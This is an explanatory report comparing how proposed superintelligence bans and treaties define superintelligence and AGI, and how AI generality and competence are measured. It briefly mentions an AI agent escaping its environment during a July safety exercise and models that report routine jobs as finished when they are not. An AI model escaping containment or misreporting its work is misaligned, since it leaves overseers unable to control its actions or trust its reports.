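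GPT-4, released in 2023, is above the 10^25 threshold, so the pause would cover new development at that scale. Because the pause applies to development, it would not by itself take GPT-4 or Claude Fable 5.2 off the market, but it would stop most upgrades. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Under the pause, that kind of work on a model above the threshold would have had to wait until a new cabinet department was set up.

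The wording matters because the penalties are severe. The sponsors' summary provides for up to 20 years in prison, which they compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and for a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. ABC News reports that the 20-year maximum would apply in some cases. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An executive who released a model knowing it might have a forbidden trait could therefore be prosecuted, even if they hoped it didn't.

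The word "possess" extends the risk to other companies. A business that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own servers presumably possesses the model, while someone who uses ChatGPT through a website does not, because the model stays on OpenAI's computers.

### Three conditions at once

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, or S. 2938, uses much of the same language with a very different result. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), superintelligence is AI that exhibits, or that someone could easily modify to exhibit, "all of the characteristics" on a list of three:

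1. It can enable a device or software to operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can enable a device or software to match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, including decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour.
3. It can enable a device or software to "potentially exhibit the capacity" to modify or enhance its own functions independently, in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

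The first condition is autonomy, and the second combines generality with competence. This is the closest any of the bills comes to Aguirre's test. The third condition, that a system be able to change itself, is not part of Aguirre's test.

The second condition in S. 2938 is almost identical to the main definition in the Sanders and Casar summary, and both texts include systems that someone could easily modify to meet the definition. But Sanders and Casar do not require autonomy, and they list self-modification as a precursor trait instead. Their bill would therefore ban a system for meeting this condition alone, while S. 2938 requires two others as well.

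A little arithmetic shows how much the structure matters. Suppose a lawyer gives a 50% chance that a court would find any particular item satisfied, and suppose the items are independent. The chance that a model satisfies all three conditions in S. 2938 is

0.5^3 = 12.5%

while the chance that it has at least one of six precursor traits is

1 − 0.5^6 ≈ 98.4%

The real gap would be smaller because a model with one of these abilities tends to have the others. For example, a model that is good at programming is likely to be good at both hacking and AI research. Even so, the lawyer could be equally unsure about every item and still be confident that one bill covers the model and the other doesn't.

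On a plain reading, today's agents are close to meeting all three conditions of this definition but probably still fall outside it. The third condition is hedged with "potentially" and "could plausibly", so a model that can write and test improvements to its own scaffold might satisfy it. The second requires a system only to match human performance across most tasks, not exceed it. The first is the hardest to meet. Anthropic's models worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for 30 hours, which is a long stretch, but the objective was specific and a proof checker is hardly an open-ended environment. An agent that ran a business for a year would be a much clearer case.

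A plain chat assistant without the agent's tools would probably get the same verdict as the agent. The first condition concerns what the AI can enable other software to do, and the model behind the chat assistant can enable a scaffold to work autonomously.

S. 2938 does not ban superintelligence, so a developer whose model met all three conditions would not be breaking the law. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of models above 10^26 FLOP to take part and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Developers that deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would use the definition of superintelligence in its studies, and would propose options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation, if it "seems likely to arise". Congress would then decide whether to act on those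 proposals. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists two cosponsors, one from each party, and no action since the bill was referred to committee on the day of its introduction.

Even the testing requirement might miss many current models. Most Claude models from 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so Anthropic would not have to submit them. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different threshold, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution before it took effect. The ban on deployment applies only when a developer releases a model outside its own custody. The Sanders and Casar bill also covers internal use, which matters because the July escape happened during OpenAI's own safety exercise.

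### Bars far above present systems

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter, in October 2025. According to Wikwiand's *Superintelligence ban*, the signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

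The Statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This definition requires more generality and competence than any other in these texts. "All humans" includes the best specialist in each field, and "essentially all" means that strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. The Statement does not require autonomy. No system available in December 2026 meets this description. A model that proves new theorems clearly falls short if it sometimes reports that a routine job is finished when it is not.

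The Statement's signatories want to prohibit development, which starts well before there is a finished system to test. If OpenAI trained a successor to GPT-6.2 Astra, the Statement, which is only a couple of sentences long, has no threshold for deciding whether the company would be developing superintelligence or just a better product.

An earlier open letter, from March 2023, used a named model as its threshold, calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a separate draft bill, quotes the letter alongside the Statement. The threshold is crude, but it settles the question about present systems, because every leading model since the letter would have exceeded it.

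The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt frontier AI development, has drafted a treaty that sets a high threshold for superintelligence but also strictly limits AI below it. The draft appears in Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which defines superintelligence as AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition is close to the second one in the Sanders and Casar bill, and no present system meets it.

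The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would apply before such a system exists. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need monitoring. The agreement would also prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, even if it uses very little compute.

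The training limit is a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. By the usual approximation, a developer could train a model with 20 billion weights on about 8 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP

A limit of 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a useful small model, which with the methods of 2026 might be better than GPT-4 at many tasks. The model would be far below the scale of the frontier models. Training another model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure in the range Kaplan describes, would exceed the limit by a factor of 90.

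Scher and colleagues' proposal is relatively lenient toward existing products. They want to stop capabilities from advancing while preserving access to current, safe applications. If governments adopted the agreement in December 2026, people could presumably keep using Claude Fable 5.2 to write software, but Anthropic could not train a larger successor or use the model to discover better training methods.

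Sanders and Casar would ban models that can accelerate AI research, while Scher and colleagues would ban the research itself and leave the models in use. The second approach is better for keeping present assistants legal, but inspectors would have to know what people are doing with a model as well as what it can do. Verifying research is harder than counting chips, especially when a few people with a legal model can do a lot of research.

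### Prohibiting particular capabilities

ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, takes an approach closer to the precursor list. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2024) proposes measures to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It would prohibit AI that improves other AI, AI capable of breaking out of its environment, and "unbounded" AI, for which developers cannot justify in advance what the system will and will not be able to do. It would also use a licensing system to keep general systems from reaching superhuman ability.

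None of the first three prohibitions requires a system to be general or as good as a person at most tasks. The July escape is a fairly clear example of AI breaking out of its environment, so current agents have already violated that prohibition. AI companies also use their models to help build new ones. The third prohibition may be the broadest, because developers often discover what a language model can do only after training it, and on a strict reading this made even GPT-4 unbounded.

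*Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, reports that ControlAI has since drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK Parliament. The bill aims to prevent the development of superintelligent systems in the UK and beyond. It is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law because Parliament gives it so little time.

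The table separates the clauses of the Sanders and Casar bill because they lead to such different answers.

| Text | Autonomy | Generality | Competence | Present systems on a plain reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar: summary's main definition | Not required | Broad range of tasks | Matches people | Covers current assistants and agents, perhaps GPT-4 |
| Sanders and Casar: bill's main definition | Not required | Most domains or tasks | Exceeds people | Arguable |
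| Sanders and Casar: disempowerment | Implied | Not required | Able to destroy or disempower humanity | Covers none known |
| Sanders and Casar: precursor traits | Only for some traits | Not required | Depends on the trait | Covers leading agents and probably assistants |
| Sanders and Casar: pause | Not required | Not required | None; 10^25 FLOP | Stops development at GPT-4's scale and above |
| S. 2938 (testing, no ban) | Long periods, open-ended settings, broad objectives | Most domains or tasks | Matches people, and may modify itself | Probably not yet |
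| Statement on Superintelligence | Not required | Essentially all tasks | Far above every human | Covers none |
| Scher and colleagues | Implied | Not required | Able to destroy humanity | Existing safe uses continue; larger new models banned |
| *A Narrow Path* | Only for some capabilities | Not required for most | Depends on the capability | Covers leading agents, perhaps GPT-4 |

### Too broad, or aimed at nothing

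Reason objects that the Sanders and Casar bill would ban systems for what they could do instead of for harm they have done, and that it would outlaw AI in use today. Other critics of these proposals object that nobody can ban what does not exist. Roll Call, for example, describes both superintelligence and AGI as theoretical. Each objection fits a different part of the Sanders and Casar bill, since its disempowerment clause describes something nobody has built and its precursor clause describes products that companies sell.

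The objection that superintelligence doesn't exist yet is weak on its own. Governments agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, although none were there, and many countries prohibit human reproductive cloning, though nobody has shown that it has happened. A ban is easiest to pass before an industry depends on the thing it forbids. The stronger objection, which Wikwiand reports, is that no precise threshold separates advanced AGI from superintelligence, so a ban would be hard to define and enforce. The earlier bans don't have this problem, since an inspector can tell a bomb in orbit from a weather satellite.

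Supporters of a ban have a reason to accept a somewhat broad definition. They argue, as Wikwiand also reports, that containment may fail once AI surpasses human intelligence, and that even limited experiments could do irreversible harm. If they are right, a law that covers only finished superintelligence comes too late, and legislators have to prohibit something earlier. The earlier the stage they prohibit, the more likely the ban is to cover some current products. Some people in the industry would still rather take that risk. ABC News quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who expects the current path to end in "an existential catastrophe" and supports a ban on developing superintelligence.

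The Alliance for Secure AI did not endorse the bill from Sanders and Casar. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the group, told Roll Call that the two deserve credit for taking the risk of superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

Casar now seems interested in a smaller bill. Reason reports that in November he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and suggested that some Republicans might support it. When an interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it. If the skinny bill used the first precursor trait, it would be much shorter but might cover almost as many frontier models, since they already accelerate AI research.

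## Generality: how breadth is defined and measured

Aguirre and several of the bills treat breadth as a mark of dangerous AI, but "general" can mean two things. It can mean that a system can take on an open-ended range of tasks, including tasks nobody trained it for, or that it covers the whole range of human cognitive abilities without large gaps. GPT-4 easily meets the first standard but falls far short of the second.

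Both ideas are about as old as the term. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, trace "AGI" to Mark Gubrud, who in 1997 described systems usable in "essentially any phase of operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. That is close to full coverage. Ben Goertzel's 2007 book, which took the term as its title, described systems that solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve new ones, which is closer to open-endedness. (It also mentioned self-understanding and autonomous self-control, which most later definitions of generality leave out.)

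### An open-ended range of tasks

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models had already reached artificial general intelligence. Agüera y Arcas is a Google vice president who thinks next-word prediction is a special task, and Norvig is a computer scientist at Stanford.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig start from what makes a system narrow. IBM's Deep Blue only played chess, and MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatment. Training one system on several such tasks doesn't make it general, because engineers still pick every task in advance. A language model, by contrast, can do things its designers never thought of. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig list five kinds of breadth: topics, tasks, languages, modalities (text, images, sound and so on) and "instructability".

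Instructability matters most to the argument. Instructability depends on in-context learning, in which a model learns a new task from the prompt without changing its weights. A user can give a few worked examples or just describe the task. For example, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig invent the word "equiantonyms" for opposites with the same number of letters. A model that has never seen the word can still look for pairs, such as "give" and "take". A model can therefore attempt any task someone can describe, including tasks that weren't in its training data.

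The essay's claim is more modest than its title. It covers information tasks that people can do, that can be posed and answered in ordinary language, and that have measurable results. That leaves out physical work and probably a good deal of management. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admit that the models of 2023 invented court cases and got simple arithmetic wrong. They compare these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though it was slow and unreliable by later standards.

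The comparison with ENIAC is helpful, but programmability is a fairly precise property, so one can tell that ENIAC had it and its predecessors lacked it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe general intelligence as a scorecard with many dimensions, which makes it harder to tell when a system has passed. Within about a week, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected their claim that AGI is already here, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023).

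Agüera y Arcas went further when Musser interviewed him in 2026. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he said, which would make even the first large language models general, though they were barely articulate. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters language also gains a much broader ability. Musser points out that this isn't true of people, who can lose language to brain damage and still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning. A *Nature* commentary, described in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, makes the bolder claim that AI has also reached human level.

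Aguirre's test for generality is open-ended, so GPT-4 passes it. If a ban uses this meaning, the generality criterion exempts almost no modern chatbot, and useful products stay legal only if they fall short on competence or autonomy.

### The European Union's legal test

The EU's AI Act already uses open-ended generality as a legal category. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act doesn't list those tasks, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a precise list is not feasible. As a rough indicator, the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt.

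The threshold is roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. By the usual approximation, 10^23 FLOP would train such a model on

10^23 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

or about 17 trillion. GPT-4 took about 200 times as much compute as the threshold. Every leading assistant and agent on sale in December 2026 is a general-purpose model under this test.

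The Commission uses training compute only to presume that a model is general-purpose, because it considers compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a smaller model can qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks. The definition also excludes models that only play chess or video games, however much compute they took to train. The Commission would therefore exclude MuZero, which Aguirre rates as strongly general.

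The EU's low threshold for generality is workable because the consequences of meeting it are mild. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose model has to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier safety duties normally begin at 10^25 FLOP. A ban that used the phrase "significant generality" with the same low threshold would outlaw models far smaller than GPT-4.

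The Commission has left open the option of using benchmarks in future. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes testing models in four cognitive domains, including quantitative and logical reasoning, and combining the results into a single measure of generality. Adopting this measure would bring the European test somewhat closer to full coverage.

### Ten abilities and one score

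*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of full coverage. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Marcus and Yoshua Bengio.

Hendrycks and colleagues based their list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human intelligence. Psychologists built the model by giving people many different tests and finding statistically which scores rise and fall together, presumably because those tests draw on the same broad ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues started from 16 broad abilities, dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and built their ten from the rest. Each of the ten is worth 10 points out of 100.

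| Ability | Examples of what a test asks for | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete; explain an economic term | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document; correct typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip under constraints; work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
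| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in order; answer questions about a film just watched | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the ending of a draft discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; notice that Napoleon never campaigned in South Africa | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count people in a picture; rotate a shape mentally; generate an image | 0 | 4 |
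| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; compare two rhythms | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text quickly; react to a signal; draw circles with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The test is a set of task descriptions, so developers have no fixed exam to train on. Anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time, although two graders may reach different totals. Each ability is worth at most ten points, so superhuman mathematics earns nothing extra to offset poor vision. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, a higher standard than having a college degree.

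GPT-5 did best with text. In working memory, it got both points for text, neither point for sound, and one of four for images and video. It was quick at reading, writing and simple arithmetic but earned no points on the other seven speed tests, which include reaction time and moving a pointer.

In reasoning, it lost two of the four points for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) and the single point for adapting to an unstated rule. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, suspect that the trouble with visual puzzles was mostly perception. On one visual IQ test, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given text descriptions of the puzzles instead of pictures. Khoja also co-wrote the framework paper, so he has some stake in the framework.

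The two memory rows cover retrieval, which concerns what a model already knows, and storage, which concerns what it learns after training. On retrieval, GPT-5 got four of six points for producing ideas and words fluently and none of the four points for avoiding invented facts. It scored zero on every part of storage. Its weights stayed fixed, so it kept nothing from one conversation to the next unless software put the information back into the text it was given.

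Developers often use long prompts or saved notes to make up for a model's lack of long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness, and argue that very long prompts become costly and unreliable over weeks of work. Yet an agent with good notes could answer the sample question about yesterday's draft. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and judge only what it accomplishes. A grader who agreed with them might give an agent several points for memory storage, where a grader who tested the model alone would give none.

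### Models since GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues do not seem to have scored any model released in 2026. Their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared in November, still used scores from the original paper. The 57% figure is therefore more than a year old, and it would be a mistake to apply it to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

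Models have become much better at reasoning about unfamiliar situations since then. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached 66% in September with the standard harness. The benchmark isn't part of the ten-ability score, but a model that improved this much would probably earn some of the reasoning points that GPT-5 missed.

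Memory is less clear. Codex lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes between context windows, which suggests that the model's weights still don't store what happens during a job. Khoja and Hiscott think that memory storage is the only one of the ten abilities that needs a breakthrough, and that ordinary engineering can fix the rest. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

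Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, written when GPT-5.4 was current, calls the models "impressively general, but not yet AGI". He expects an agent built on GPT-5.4 to beat GPT-5's score, especially on memory, but doubts it would reach 100% on every ability. He also guesses that 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark. Burnell and colleagues, who have a similar worry, propose ten faculties of their own and find large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowing what one knows). The profiles they show are for hypothetical systems.

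### Average or minimum

A total can hide the complete absence of an ability. Suppose a system scores 100% on nine of the ten abilities and zero on long-term memory storage:

average = (9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90%

minimum = 0%

Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and say such a system would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. That works for researchers, but a court has to decide whether a system is legal, so a statute needs a rule for making that decision from the ten scores.

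Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows how much the rule matters. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p, where s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n abilities:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, and in the limit only the lowest score counts. Using an early version of GPT-5's scores, Fourati gets 58% at p = 1, 16% at p = 0 (the geometric mean), and 0% at p = −1. His preferred measure, which averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1, gives 24%. The geometric mean is above zero only because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number.

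A ban on systems that average at least 90% would cover the system with amnesia, but a ban on systems that score at least 90% on every ability would not. The case for a minimum on every ability is that people worry about AGI partly because it could replace a person completely, and a system that forgets everything overnight can't easily do that. Khoja and Hiscott write that a system is arguably "only as strong as its weakest link". A minimum would also exempt more of the products people use now.

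But a developer could easily evade a minimum by removing a model's ability to process sound. The model would score zero on auditory processing but remain just as good at hacking. The rule would also wrongly imply that a deaf person who scores very low on auditory processing lacks general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median adult on all ten of their faculties. If the faculties were independent, only 0.5^10 of people, or about one in a thousand, would manage that. The real share must be higher, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but most people would still fail.

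Another problem is that a minimum can change suddenly. Suppose an upgrade raised GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30% and changed nothing else. Its average would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would jump from zero to about 54%. If a system were already excellent at everything except memory, a single breakthrough could turn a legal product into a prohibited one, and regulators watching only the lowest score would get little warning.

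The average has a different weakness because it counts all abilities equally. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, and ten of those points came from seeing and hearing. Sight helps an agent use a computer, but recognizing rhythm better hardly makes it more dangerous.

The bills use neither rule explicitly. "Most domains or tasks", the phrase in S. 2938 and the main definition in the Sanders and Casar bill, amounts to counting how many domains meet the threshold. GPT-5 got full marks in only two of the ten abilities, so it would fail that test. A lawyer could argue that it passes by dividing cognitive work into office tasks, most of which involve text. The Statement on Superintelligence uses "essentially all", which is close to a minimum rule.

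A more sensible rule might ban models that reach a minimum level in every one of a few abilities that serious harm requires, such as reasoning, planning and perhaps memory. Developers could not evade it by removing an ability that isn't on the list, such as hearing. The rule would still miss some dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define AI that can engineer a pandemic or run a cyberwar, and note that such systems could arrive before AGI.

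### Inefficient learning and missing originality

Some AGI pioneers deny that present models are general, and test scores would not settle their objections. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet or use so much computing power on simple questions. He said it would be more compact than a person, would have read less, and would learn and reason better.

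Agüera y Arcas and Norvig respond to such criticism by asking whether it is prescriptive or empirical. A prescriptive critic says that a system must work in a certain way to count as AGI, even if it passes every test. An empirical critic predicts that a method will fail, and tests can disprove that prediction. As a prescription, Bach's standard has no place in a ban, because an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether it learned from a thousand books or from the whole web.

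Inefficiency does matter for enforcement, however, because more efficient learning weakens any limit on training compute. If a developer could train a model as large as the one in the 9 × 10^25 FLOP example on a thousandth of the text, training compute would fall to 9 × 10^22 FLOP. That is below the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model and less than a tenth of the training limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty. A ban that relied on compute would then not cover the system that Bach would call intelligent.

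Goertzel told Musser that GPT-6 Astra lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself. His experience is some evidence, but Astra also helped prove a bound on gaps between primes that mathematicians had not reached before. Even if he is right about the spark, a hacking agent is dangerous if it can do expert work faster and run as a thousand copies at once.

Originality matters more to a ban on recursive self-improvement. If better AI depends on ideas that models can't produce, self-improvement will stall whenever people stop supplying them. Still, a drafter would be unwise to make originality part of the definition. Burnell and colleagues note that people usually call work creative when it is new and good, and that whether something new is good is a highly subjective judgment. A company facing prosecution could find an expert to testify that its model's best ideas were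 derivative.

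## Competence: whether machines have reached human level

Breadth alone doesn't make a system worth banning. A chatbot that attempts every task and fails at most of them is general in Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's sense, but it poses no threat. Most definitions of AGI therefore also require a level of competence, and whether today's models reach it depends largely on which human they have to match.

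### A random adult, a professional or the best in the world

Take one task, translating a contract from Portuguese into Korean. Suppose, for illustration, that one adult in 1,000 can do this professionally, that nobody else can do it at all, and that a model does it better than 40% of the professionals. The share of adults who do better than the model is

0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006

so the model beats 99.94% of adults. It is still worse than the typical translator and much worse than the best one. A comparison with all humans combined, as in the Statement on Superintelligence, is harsher again, and no single person could pass it.

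*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, specifies that a system should be compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, that means only people fluent in English. The system's rating is the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, regardless of how it does on the rest.

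| Level | Standard on most cognitive tasks | Definition of AGI that Morris and colleagues place here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equals or slightly beats an unskilled person | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Many older ones, including that of DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | OpenAI's charter |
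| 5. Superhuman | Beats every human | |

In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging. They judged it Competent at writing short essays and simple code but weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the same rating to systems from about 2024, and Todd notes that the 2025 update of the DeepMind paper still went no higher than Emerging. These ratings all predate the models now on sale, and mathematics is no longer a good example of a weakness.

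The rating depends on the comparison group. ChatGPT could probably already beat a random adult at most written tasks in 2023. Todd defends the stricter comparison because employers don't hire random people for most jobs. That argument suits worries about AI replacing workers better than worries about misuse. If the model in the example were a hacker instead of a translator, it would be worse than the typical professional but would still let the other 999 adults carry out professional-grade attacks.

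DeepMind researchers have since changed which people they would compare AI with. Burnell and colleagues, three of whom worked on the earlier paper, propose a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. In the contract example, that group is far easier to beat than translators are. The change matters less for the faculties they want to test, such as attention and reasoning, which nearly everyone uses, than it would for trades that few people learn. They also write that even a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would need more scrutiny, because no sample contains the full range of human ability.

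Neither scheme bases a system's competence rating on whether it acts alone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that *Levels of AGI* grades autonomy separately, according to how people and systems work together. A machine that only answered questions could therefore reach the Superhuman level.

### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in *Nature* in February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. The four work at the University of California San Diego, in fields that include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They compare AI with an individual person, who makes mistakes and can't do most other people's jobs, which is a less demanding standard than the one Morris and colleagues use.

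They begin with a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They concede that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but people can recognise clear cases without one. For example, a human has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. The difference is breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth in each.

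People judge each other's understanding by conversation, behaviour and the problems someone can solve, without looking inside anyone's head. Chen and colleagues think fairness requires judging machines the same way.

Their evidence comes in three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in the university's account of the article:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a separate experiment at the university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did actual humans.
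- **Expert level:** gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues hold that leading models have reached the Turing-test and expert levels. They do not require the superhuman level for general intelligence, because hardly any humans reach it. Chen told Johnson that people often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence.

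Much of the article answers objections, often by comparing models to people with the same supposed defect. Models invent facts, but people also have false memories and assert them with confidence. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Models need far more examples than a child does, but someone who takes ten years to master chess plays as well as someone who takes one year.

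Daniel Story pointed out in the discussion at Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent when they define general intelligence by what humans can do but call it an "anthropocentric bias" to count what humans do with their bodies. A bill can avoid this problem by saying "cognitive tasks" and listing them.

A more serious difficulty is that a few impressive results are much weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person. Human abilities tend to come together, so someone who wins a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad can almost certainly organise a plumber. In spring 2026, when models had already reached gold-medal level, Todd judged them worse than almost everyone at organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. "Almost all cognitive tasks" covers the whole range, but the expert tier mainly samples the tasks at which models are strongest.

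In the same discussion, Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argues that knowing how an answer came about is part of the evidence, and that using this knowledge is not a bias. He gives the example of a grocery shopper, who can normally tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been making imitation fruit.

Maudlin also revives an old objection to the Turing test. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could pass any typed examination, though only the people who filled it in would be intelligent. Like Bach's objection, this may be right about intelligence but irrelevant to a ban, since a table that held a working attack on every bank would be as dangerous as an intelligent machine that produced the same attacks. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without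 Thought*, comes close to making this point. He objects that the tests are circular because engineers build language models to produce the signs the tests look for, but he concedes that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell apart from one that codes.

Some of the criticism concerns performance. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues mistake benchmark scores for real-world flexibility. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to give a firm verdict, while the models still tended to answer confidently. An employer would count that as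 a lack of competence, regardless of how the model works internally.

The blog post *Turing cycles* argues that the question of whether AI has reached human-level intelligence is flawed, because such intelligence is a "grab bag" of abilities. The answer is therefore "yes in a sense" and also no in a sense. That seems about right, but a judge deciding whether a product is illegal needs a yes or no answer.

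### The Oracle of Delphi

Chen and colleagues concede that present models "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted", and that even coding agents typically start work only when a user gives them a task. This concession matters a great deal for a ban. They argue, however, that intelligence doesn't require such autonomy, and compare the models to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately when asked and otherwise does nothing.

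Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, found this far too hasty. Conner considers it at least plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. If so, today's language models don't qualify. Quattrociocchi and colleagues likewise count the lack of persistent goals against present systems.

A ban can be applied without settling what intelligence requires. In Aguirre's terms, the *Nature* argument supports the claim that machines have generality and intelligence, but leaves open whether they are autonomous. That argument would be enough to bring an oracle under the main definition in the Sanders and Casar summary, but not under S. 2938 or into Aguirre's top licensing tier, both of which require autonomy.

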